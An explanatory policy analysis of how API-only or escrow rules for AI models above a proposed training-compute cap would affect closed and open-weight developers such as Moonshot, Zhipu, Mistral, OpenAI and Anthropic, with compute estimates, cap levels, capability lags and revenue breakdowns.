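# How restricted-use rules for large AI models would burden open-weight developers and different countries

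## What would an API-only or escrow rule require?

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the amount of computation that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several groups of researchers have proposed that states adopt one by treaty, to stop companies from building systems that nobody could control. Some existing models would already exceed the limit, so the treaty's drafters would have to decide what people may still do with them. The drafters could leave those models unrestricted, allow them only as a hosted service (an API-only rule), or place them with a custodian (an escrow rule).

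In training, a developer sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model produces from a given input. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, distinguish FLOP from FLOPS, the number of operations a chip or cluster of chips can perform per second. They admit that compute is only an indirect proxy for danger, but prefer it because a regulator can count it and act on it before a model exists, whereas tests of a finished model can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

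*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download and freely modify. It avoids "open source" because many releases called that leave out the training data or the full code. Even without these, a user who has the weights and the hardware can run the model, train it further on new data, remove its safeguards and share copies that the developer cannot recall.

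A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or of hosts under contract. Customers use it through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send queries and receive answers. The operator can log or refuse any query, and can withdraw the model. Customers can sometimes adapt the model, but only with the tools the operator offers. Open-weight developers often sell API access to their models alongside the free download.

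### What a cap leaves open

A cap forbids training above the limit starting on the day the agreement takes effect (the cut-off date). An over-cap model is one that a developer trained above the limit before that date. The cap doesn't forbid keeping, running or giving away over-cap models, so these models need a separate rule.

The most detailed draft agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, fifteen articles of treaty text with commentary that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which would act by consensus.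 No party could allow a training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs would need no approval.

Most of the remaining articles are meant to enforce that limit. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The authors calculate that 16 such chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while 10,000 would need little more than a day. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards and restrict research that makes training more efficient. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says it targets hardware because software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. That is a problem for an API-only or escrow rule, since both govern software.

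Existing models would stay in use. Scher and colleagues write that there are legitimate reasons to keep running current services such as ChatGPT. But any further training of a model that predates the agreement would count as post-training, and no such run could exceed 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models.

The draft contains neither an API-only rule nor an escrow rule, so any burden from such a rule would come from a provision that other drafters would have to add. APIs come up only in the commentary, as something the coalition might deny to countries outside it. The provision closest to escrow lets the coalition's technical body ask for a copy of the final model after a monitored training run. It covers new models below the cap, which their developers could still use. The authors concede that nobody can feasibly stop people from using weights that are already public.

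Scher and colleagues give a reason to add such a rule. A limit on training is enough only while no existing model is dangerous merely to run. If someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe in use, or that could automate a large part of AI research, governments also have to control its use, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive measures. In August 2025, they thought that existing models did not obviously fit either description.

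Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (1 December 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described this as an initial measure to slow the process by which AI systems help to build better ones. The waiting period is experimental and voluntary. It also restricts the use of a finished model, and Anthropic can impose it only because it controls the weights. A developer that had published its weights could follow the same rule itself but could not impose it on anyone else.

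### Where things stand

No compute agreement is in force, and talks between the United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have so far been about other issues. In September 2026 they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). On 20 November President Trump announced that he and President Xi would set "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had given details of their content or timing. The part that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described that day, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, concerns human involvement in major military operations and sets no limit on training.

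All existing restraint on training comes from companies acting voluntarily. Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September. Neither decision binds a competitor. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist and that many of its numbers are best guesses. Nobody has adopted a restricted-use rule, so any statement about who would bear its burden is a forecast.

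### The options for an over-cap model

The table shows five options that cover most of the possible rules, each in its simplest form. Real rules could combine them, for instance by sealing the largest models and leaving the rest on an API.

| Option | Who holds the weights | Who may run the model | Who may modify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted use | The developer and, if it has published them, anyone with a copy | Anyone with a copy | Anyone with a copy, up to any limit on post-training |
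| API-only | The developer and approved hosts | The developer and approved hosts, on controlled servers; everyone else sends queries | The developer, within the agreed limits; users only through the host's tools, if at all |
| Escrow with continued use | A custodian, with working copies on servers that it supervises | The developer or a host, under the custodian's supervision; everyone else sends queries | Nobody without the custodian's consent |
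| Sealed escrow | The custodian alone | Nobody until agreed conditions are met | Nobody until agreed conditions are met |
| Deletion | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

On paper, an API-only rule is the lighter of the two restrictions. States would need to list the models over the cap, which requires knowing or estimating how much compute went into each. They would also have to forbid developers from giving the weights to anyone except approved hosts, set a security standard for those hosts, and decide whether customers may still fine-tune a model through the API.

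An API-only rule would also require inspectors to find out which model is running and on whose behalf, which the MIRI draft does not. Under the draft, they mainly have to tell training from running, and it suggests crude but workable ways to do so, such as connecting chips with cables too slow for training. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-author about their October 2026 working paper. The paper proposes that, for perhaps ten years, makers produce chips that can only run existing models instead of chips that can train new ones. Holliday says makers could set up these chips to run only approved models, which might help with part of the inspectors' task. This would be a third way to restrict use, with the control in the hardware and no need for a custodian, but it would not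 affect the ordinary chips that people already own.

Escrow requires a custodian that rival governments trust with some of the most valuable files in the world. It also requires terms of release and someone to decide when they are met. Most importantly, it requires some assurance that the developer has not kept a copy, which is hard to provide because copying a file doesn't change the original. Escrow is harder to operate if the model stays in use, because the custodian then has to supervise a data centre and everyone with access to it, rather than just guard a storage device holding sealed weights.

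### Two firms with the same model

Suppose two companies, Lockhart and Openshaw, each have one model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit in the MIRI draft, and the models are equally good. Lockhart keeps its weights private and sells access through an API. Openshaw published its weights a year before the cut-off date. It also runs a paid API, competing with other hosts of the same model, and earns the rest of its income by helping customers adapt the model on their own machines.

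If use is unrestricted, both can continue as before, but neither may train a larger successor. Under the draft's limit, either may do a post-training run of up to 10^23 FLOP on its old model, which is 2 per cent of the compute used for the original training.

Lockhart already works much as an API-only rule would require. It may have to get its servers approved and give up a plan or two, but its customers would notice little. Openshaw has to take down its download page and loses the consulting income that depends on customers holding the weights, which leaves it with its API. Whether the API can support the company depends on its serving capacity (the chips and power it has for answering queries) and on what happens to the copies already in circulation. Openshaw might gain customers if rival hosts obey the rule and lose their right to serve the model, but if they ignore it, Openshaw will be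 following a rule that its competitors do not.

Under escrow with continued use, both Lockhart and Openshaw can go on selling queries. Lockhart has to trust an outsider with weights that it has spent a great deal to keep secret, while Openshaw gives up no secret because its weights are already widely copied. Sealed escrow stops both companies' official services, but Openshaw's model goes on running wherever someone kept a copy and no inspector looks. Deletion has the same result, except that it also destroys Lockhart's model permanently, while copies of Openshaw's very likely survive.

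The burden therefore falls mostly on the open-weight firm under one option but can fall mostly on the closed firm under another, even though their models are identical. Openshaw's burden may also be temporary. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling threefold each year. If that continued after the cut-off date, a new model trained just under the cap could match both firms' models in about a year and a half, and the draft does not ban publishing its weights. Openshaw would then be back in its old business. The draft restricts research to prevent that kind of progress, so the burden on Openshaw lasts only as long as those restrictions work.

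### The claim

The common claim is that restricted-use rules would take little from closed laboratories, which already keep their weights and sell access, but would deprive open-weight developers of their business, which is publishing weights. On this view, those developers' home countries would therefore resist an agreement containing such a rule.

The claim that closed laboratories lose little looks right for Lockhart under an API-only rule but plainly wrong under sealed escrow, so it does not hold for restricted-use rules in general. Openshaw's losses depend on how much of its income requires other people to hold the weights, and that share will differ between real companies. The inference from companies to countries is the least secure. A government may care more about a model's domestic users than about the firm that made it, or more about a rival's next model than about either. In that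 case, the losses of its open-weight developers would be a poor guide to whether it signs.

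## Whose models would lie above the cap?

Lockhart and Openshaw, the two imaginary companies, both had models above the cap, but real open-weight developers might not. Published proposals put the cap anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Most of the leading open-weight models whose training compute is known used between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A cap at the bottom of the range would restrict these models along with the closed ones, while a cap at the top would not restrict the open-weight models.

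### The caps on offer

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for enforcing international agreements on AI. Four of them name a level above which states would ban training. Scher and colleagues set the lowest, at 10^24, and Al Ramiah and colleagues set theirs at 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, both from 2025, set the level at 10^27, with a licence required from 10^25 upwards. The other four proposals are about verification and don't specify a level.

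Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had earlier proposed a cap of 10^24, a thousandth of the later figure. Under that draft, states would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of any system above the cap. Read literally, the ban covers existing models and makes no exception for offering a model through an API or leaving it with a custodian. Anyone with a downloaded copy of an over-cap model would have to delete it.

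One reason for a low cap is to leave a safety margin. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and that methods keep improving. They acknowledge that their limit lies below some existing models and point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed by name the warships that its parties had to scrap. The comparison is loose, because their draft lets existing models keep running, but a restricted-use rule would need a similar list of models.

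Enforcement is a reason to set the cap higher. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. They cannot rule out that an owner could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000. A site with 10,000 such chips could break a cap of 10^24 in little more than a day, but would need more than three years to break one of 10^27.

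A high cap might be lowered over time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that states would have to lower it as dangerous abilities came to need less compute, and Miotti's 2023 draft provides for a review at least once a year. A model that was below the cap on the cut-off date could be above it after a few revisions. The drafters would have to decide whether the restricted-use rule then applied to that model, or they could avoid the problem by setting a separate limit for the use of existing models, which need not match the limit on new training.

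### How to estimate a model's training compute

If a developer has published a model's size and the amount of data used to train it, anyone can estimate the compute with one multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations, then works out how to adjust the parameter, which takes about four more.

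The word "active" is there because many recent models are mixtures of experts. Their designers split the network into parts and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Meta did not split Llama 3.1 405B in this way, so all 405 billion of its parameters count. With about 15.6 trillion tokens, the result is:

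6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's model has fewer total parameters than the other, yet it took more than eleven times the compute. A model's total parameter count is therefore a bad guide to whether it is above a cap.

The formula covers only the main training run. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI, estimates that training the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 took 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3, which presumably accounts for most of the extra 7 × 10^23 FLOP. If so, post-training used several times the 10^23 FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow for post-training an existing model.

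The drafts also define an operation differently. Scher and colleagues count every operation, whatever its precision. Miotti's 2023 draft defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. A lawyer could argue that such training hardly counts, so the definition would need fixing before anyone relied on it.

Closed developers seldom publish either of the numbers needed for the formula, so Epoch AI works from public information, such as the size of the training cluster, an executive's remark about cost, or the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch used test scores to estimate the compute of models for which it already knew the figure, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 and the true figure was 7.9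 × 10^24. That error would wrongly place the model above a 10^25 cap. Governments could classify most open-weight models from public documents, but for closed models they would need access to the developers' records.

### What each cap would cover

The estimates in the table come from two Epoch lists, one with models from 2025 and early 2026 and one that stops in mid-2025. The "speculative" labels in the table are also Epoch's.

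| Model | Developer and country | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Caps it exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | DeepSeek, China | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| GLM-4.7 (2025) | Z.ai, China | Open | 4.4 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | Alibaba, China | Open | 4.8 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | OpenAI, United States | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Moonshot AI, China | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
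| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | Nvidia, United States | Open | 1.8 × 10^25 | 10^24, 10^25 |
| Mistral Large 2 (2024) | Mistral, France | Open | 2.1 × 10^25 | 10^24, 10^25 |
| Grok 2 (2024) | xAI, United States | Open | 3.0 × 10^25 | 10^24, 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Meta, United States | Open | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^24, 10^25 |
| Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 (2026) | Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, China | Open | Unknown | 10^24 almost certainly; the rest unknown |
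| Qwen3-Max (2025) | Alibaba, China | Closed | 1.5 × 10^25, speculative | 10^24, 10^25 |
| Doubao-pro (2024) | ByteDance, China | Closed | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^24, 10^25 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | OpenAI, United States | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | 10^24, 10^25 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Anthropic, United States | Closed | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative | 10^24, 10^25, probably 10^26 |
| Grok 3 (2025) | xAI, United States | Closed | 4.6 × 10^26 | 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 |
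| Grok 4 (2025) | xAI, United States | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26, speculative | 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | OpenAI, Anthropic, United States | Closed | Unknown | 10^24 and 10^25 almost certainly; the rest unknown |

The unknown rows are a serious gap because they contain the models people would most want to keep using. Mistral Large 4 also has no public estimate.

Every model in the table lies above **a cap of 10^24**. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above that level in mid-2025, including many with public weights, and the number must have grown since. As the common claim assumes, restricted-use rules at this level would reach open-weight and closed developers in all three countries, and any inequality would come from what the rules take from each developer.

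**A cap of 10^25** would be above all the Chinese open-weight models with an estimate. The four open-weight models that exceed it come from Meta, Nvidia, Mistral and xAI and date from 2024, though xAI published the weights of Grok 2 only in August 2025. The Chinese models that exceed it are closed. An API-only rule at this level would therefore force American and French firms to take down the weights of some ageing models but would not require DeepSeek to do anything. The European Union's AI Act already uses the same number to identify models that pose "systemic risks", but it imposes duties on their developers instead of banning the models.

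That division may not last beyond the 2026 models. A successor to DeepSeek-V3 with twice the active parameters and twice the tokens would take about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. According to scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Kimi K3 is a little less than twice as large as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Size alone doesn't determine whether a model is above the cap, as Llama shows, but Moonshot seems to have deliberately spent more on scale. Its argument, as genaiassembling summarises it in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, is that open developers have mostly stayed near one trillion parameters while improving what they do after the main training run, and that closed models will pull further ahead if this continues. K3 could plausibly be above 10^25 FLOP.

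Many models are too close to this line to classify. Epoch's mid-2025 list has 33 models at or above 10^25 and another 22 that Epoch thought were probably below it but could not rule out.

**A cap of 10^26 FLOP** is above the estimated training compute of every open-weight model that has an estimate. Only Grok 3 and Grok 4 are clearly over it. Epoch thinks Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and an error of the usual size in the estimate for GPT-5 would be enough to move it across the cap. An API-only rule at this level would not affect open-weight developers' existing models and would have very little effect on closed laboratories. An escrow rule at the same level would burden only closed laboratories, which is the opposite of the common claim.

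How long this would remain true depends on the cut-off date. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. It counts each new main training run once, so R1 and V3 are one model, and fine-tuned copies don't count. The projection does not separate open from closed models, but it's hard to believe that all 200 would be closed. A 10^26 cap is therefore more likely to cover both groups if the agreement comes later.

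**A cap of 10^27** may have no existing models above it. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at half that level. Josh You, an Epoch researcher, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10^27 would need at least 200,000 of the specialised chips called GPUs. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 in total at the start of that year and needed most of them for other work. The supply of chips has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is doubling every nine months. Demand for running models has grown too, so a run of this size would still compete with paying customers for chips. One of the closed models of 2026 could have passed 10^27 without anyone outside the company that trained it knowing. If none has, an agreement with this cap needs no rule for existing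 models, so no developer or country would bear the burden of one.

### How far open-weight models trail

A model below a high cap can be as capable as one above it. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number, Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 and Grok 4 scores 147.4. The difference is well within the margin of error, although Grok 4 took an estimated 86 times as much compute. A cap of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would restrict Grok 4 but leave Kimi K2.5 free to download. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores only 126, but at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP it would also be over a 10^25 cap.

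This is partly because Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4, and methods had improved. Epoch AI also describes many Chinese and open-weight developers as "compute-poor". In one year Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Firms with less compute have to get more out of each operation, and a cap on operations favours firms that are good at this.

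The gap in capability is much smaller than the gap in compute. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on its index, since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months and seven points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

Other estimates run from about two months to nine, and much of the spread comes from how people convert a difference in scores into time. The simplest way is to find the earliest closed model with the same score as the open one and count the months between them. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, does this with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and finds a lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3, 2.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.4 for GLM-5.2. Fitting a trend line through the scores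 gives an estimate that varies less from one release to the next, but scaling01 points out that the result depends on the choice of line and hides any sudden change of pace. Epoch's own figures show how imprecise the conversion is. It compares its eight-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, about twice the average lag.

The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. In October 2026 Epoch put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities alone, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* presents what appears to be this figure as a gap in general intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, which overstates what Epoch measured. But if governments are worried about cyberattacks in particular, they should look at the cyber figure.

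The nine-month figure also comes from Tom's Hardware and is mostly a forecast. The article reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of three to six months in September 2026. It then argues that the gap could grow to nine months for two reasons. The United States has made it harder for Chinese firms to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and American laboratories have become better at stopping others from training models on their outputs (distillation). Both obstacles affect Chinese developers in particular, but the article uses "Chinese" and "open-weight" interchangeably. The two groups of models overlap a good deal but are not the same.

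Its comparison of current scores is harder to dismiss. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Some of that gap comes from a recent change to the index, which added tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one for how often a model invents facts. The rest is probably there because the gap has really widened since Epoch measured it in the spring, though it's unclear by how many months.

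A cap would change the lag, and the direction of the change would depend on the cap's level. At 10^24, neither open-weight nor closed developers could train a model as large as the largest they already have. At 10^26, Moonshot could still train and publish a model with 17 times the compute of Kimi K2.5, if it could get the chips, while xAI could not train another model with as much compute as Grok 4. Open-weight developers would then have years to catch up while the frontier stayed at the same level of compute.

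## What would an API-only rule cost closed and open-weight developers?

With the cap at 10^24 FLOP, an API-only rule would cover the main models of closed and open-weight developers alike. Each developer's loss would depend on how it earns money. Hindustan Times' *China's Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley* reported in August 2025 that open developers were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on models without any direct payment, hoping to sell other services to the people who adopted them. A ban on giving a model away would therefore cost its developer only the sales that the giveaway brings in, and those sales are much harder to determine than the developer's revenue.

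### How firms that publish weights earn money

Open-weight developers now make most of their sales by running their models on their own servers. Anyone may download Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model, but analysts cited in Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* expect few customers to run it themselves because the computing costs too much. The rest pay someone else to run it. Moonshot charges by the token through its API and sells subscriptions to its chatbot and coding tools.

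Mistral does more of its business on its customers' premises. Forbes' *Kako je francuski Mistral mimo Amerike uspio izgraditi AI carstvo* describes how its engineers install and maintain models for clients, whose data never has to leave the company. 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l’IA d’entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026) portrays it mainly as a supplier to large firms and public administrations. Such contracts don't strictly need public weights, since a closed developer could also install a model for a customer it trusted. An API-only rule would forbid these installations for both open-weight and closed developers.

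Some companies publish models to help sell a related product or service. Alibaba rents out cloud servers and Nvidia sells chips, so each can gain when more people run AI models. Google does something similar with Android, a free operating system that brings its search engine and YouTube to people's phones.

K3 is free to download, but Moonshot is trying to collect fees from other companies that host it. According to NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026* (2026), K3's licence requires a commercial host to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once its cumulative revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot wants up to 30 per cent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3, though Reuters' sources say the talks are at an early stage.

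Governments also pay, as customers and as investors. Mistral has partnerships with France, Germany, Luxembourg, Greece and Estonia, and Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, has invested in the company.

Private investors have recently supplied far more cash than customers have. Zhipu raised about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) by selling shares in July 2026, about 28 times its revenue in the previous six months. LeMagIT's *Mistral AI lève trois milliards d’euros pour étendre sa « couche d’IA souveraine »* (2026) reports that Mistral raised €3 billion in September. Publishing a model helps attract this money because outsiders can test it themselves. Moonshot closed a funding round at a $20 billion valuation in June, and after releasing K3 it was seeking money at a $50 billion valuation.

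Zhipu and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong and publish half-yearly accounts. Zhipu's revenue breakdown comes from 李 (2026), *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*, a report on Zhipu's accounts for the financial site Wallstreetcn. MiniMax (2026) gives an unaudited breakdown of its own revenue. Moonshot and Mistral are private. Moonshot's API share comes from 李 (2026), *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%*, a report in China's National Business Daily that relies on a person close to the company. Mistral's chief executive gave its API share in The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*.

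Companies also quote a run rate, which is what they would earn in a year at their current pace. NDTV Profit reports August run rates for the three Chinese firms and a mid-year one for Anthropic. OpenAI's comes from Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), which cites unnamed sources.

| Company | Revenue, first half of 2026 | Where it comes from | Latest run rate |
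|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai), China | $142 million | 86.5% API and open platform; 13.5% models installed for customers | $1.6 billion (August) |
| MiniMax, China | $117 million | 63.4% open platform and enterprise services; 36.6% its own apps | $800 million (August) |
| Moonshot, China | Not public | Over 70% API | Over $1 billion (August) |
| Mistral, France | Not public | No breakdown by product; about 60% from Europe | Over $400 million (February) |
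| Anthropic, United States | Not public | Mostly access to hosted models | $65 billion (mid-2026) |
| OpenAI, United States | Not public | Mostly access to hosted models | About $70 billion (September) |

The Chinese figures go out of date quickly. At an annual run rate of $1.6 billion, Zhipu earned about $133 million in August, nearly as much as in the first half of the year. The API's share of its revenue has probably risen further since June.

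### What the rule would remove

Zhipu would lose its sales of installed models unless the customers could qualify as approved hosts. Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı* puts these sales at 128.7 million yuan, down 20.5 per cent from a year earlier, while API sales grew 28-fold. But installations are more profitable. Zhipu's gross margin was 26.4 per cent overall and 24.6 per cent on API sales, which implies about 38 per cent on everything else. The rule would therefore put 13.5 per cent of Zhipu's revenue and roughly a fifth of its gross profit at risk.

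Mistral probably has a larger share at risk, because it sells independence from foreign providers. Some clients would accept an API from a European data centre instead, and Mistral is investing €1.2 billion in data centres in Sweden. But a client that wants to be sure no outsider can see its data or switch off its model would have no reason to accept any hosted service.

Whether **third-party hosting** survives depends on who can become an approved host. If any data centre that met a security standard qualified, Microsoft could serve K3 under contract. Moonshot might even get better terms than it can now, since hosts could no longer download the weights and would have to get them from Moonshot. If governments allowed hosting only in the developer's own country, Moonshot would lose any income from American clouds, though that income is still mostly prospective. With a 30 per cent share of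 other hosts' sales, Moonshot would earn $1 billion a year only if those hosts sold about $3.3 billion of K3.

The rule would also stop outsiders from making **derivatives** of over-cap models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen family has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The derivatives bring Alibaba little direct income, but their makers find improvements and get used to building on Qwen. Public weights also let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to a model without waiting for its developer.

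Under an API-only rule, developers would also lose buyers who don't trust a foreign API. Cheung and Wang quote an interview in which Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, explained why the company opened its models. Zhipu's flagship was closed in 2024, but after DeepSeek released R1, Zhipu's leaders concluded that a company could become famous by publishing a model and then earn some money from its API and other deals. Li also said that Zhipu, as a Chinese company, had to publish its models to enter the American market at all, because there "people just don't accept your API".

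Li's two reasons imply different losses. Fame brings customers to Zhipu's API, which the rule would still allow. But an American company that refuses to send data to a Chinese server would not use that API anyway. It runs the model itself or pays an American host, and Zhipu has earned little from it either way. Losing such users would reduce Zhipu's influence now and perhaps its income later, since Ekonomim reports that Zhipu is considering revenue-sharing deals with global cloud providers. An approved American host could keep many of these users, because their data would still not go to China.

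Li's remark about trust is also too broad, since many foreign buyers evidently do pay for hosted Chinese models and apps. *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* (卜, 2026) reports that MiniMax earned 60.8 per cent of its first-half revenue outside mainland China.

Like Lockhart, a closed laboratory would keep almost all its income. It would only have to get its servers approved and inspected, and cancel any contract that puts an over-cap model on a customer's own machines. OpenAI would also have to withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but it doesn't charge for downloads.

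Approval might cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If it cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue and 5 per cent of Mistral's. This part of the burden depends on a company's size, so a closed developer as small as Mistral would bear it too.

### Serving capacity

A developer's API income can't exceed the number of tokens its chips can produce multiplied by the price per token. If it has no spare chips, it can't take on the customers who used to run its model elsewhere. Publishing the weights lets others run the model on their own chips, so the developer's supply doesn't limit its use. A summer 2025 article in Mint gave this as one reason the Chinese firms were so committed to publishing. DeepSeek could not easily buy Nvidia's chips, but American hosts could, and they were free to run its models.

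K3 was in effect an API-only model for eleven days in July 2026. Moonshot released it through its API on 16 July and did not upload the weights until 27 July. The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026) reports that Moonshot said on 19 July that demand was close to the limits of its capacity and that it had stopped selling new subscriptions. Many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. Without the weights, nobody outside Moonshot could run K3 to serve the excess demand.

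Moonshot grew despite the shortage. Its run rate rose from $300 million in June to over $1 billion in August, and NDTV Profit attributes the rise to K3, including the versions Moonshot hosts itself. By then other hosts could also run the model, so it's unclear how well Moonshot would have coped as the only host.

Other evidence also points to a shortage of compute in China. Cheung and Wang report that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's compute, and that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. Liang had some reason to stress the shortage to investors, but spending figures are consistent with his account. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a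 Washington think tank, expects Moonshot would have to spend billions of dollars on chips and energy to serve K3 to millions of monthly users.

Zhipu has admitted that capacity shortages at busy times affect the quality of its service, though one of its executives told investors that capacity was growing at a very healthy pace. Its average API price roughly doubled between January and August while the number of tokens grew more than fortyfold. Better models may explain part of the price increase, but prices also tend to rise when demand exceeds supply.

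Under an API-only rule, a firm that is short of chips can lose more than the revenue directly at risk. In Zhipu's accounts, the sales directly at risk are 13.5 per cent of revenue. The accounts don't show how many people use its models on other companies' chips. Zhipu could not serve all of these people itself if the other hosts had to stop, so it would lose some who might later have become paying customers or built products that drew others to Zhipu.

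The cap would ease the shortage somewhat, because developers could answer queries with the chips they now use for large training runs. Mistral already plans to use the same chips for customers during the day and for training at night. However, the best chips for training are not always the best for answering queries. American laboratories would also free up chips, and they have many more.

### What closed laboratories would gain

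Public weights hold prices down because any company with enough chips can sell a published model, and competition between hosts pushes its price towards the cost of running it. A closed laboratory whose model is no better can't charge much more. Reuters' *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* reports surging demand for Chinese models as cheaper alternatives to proprietary American ones. Technology shares around the world fell when Moonshot released K3, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026).

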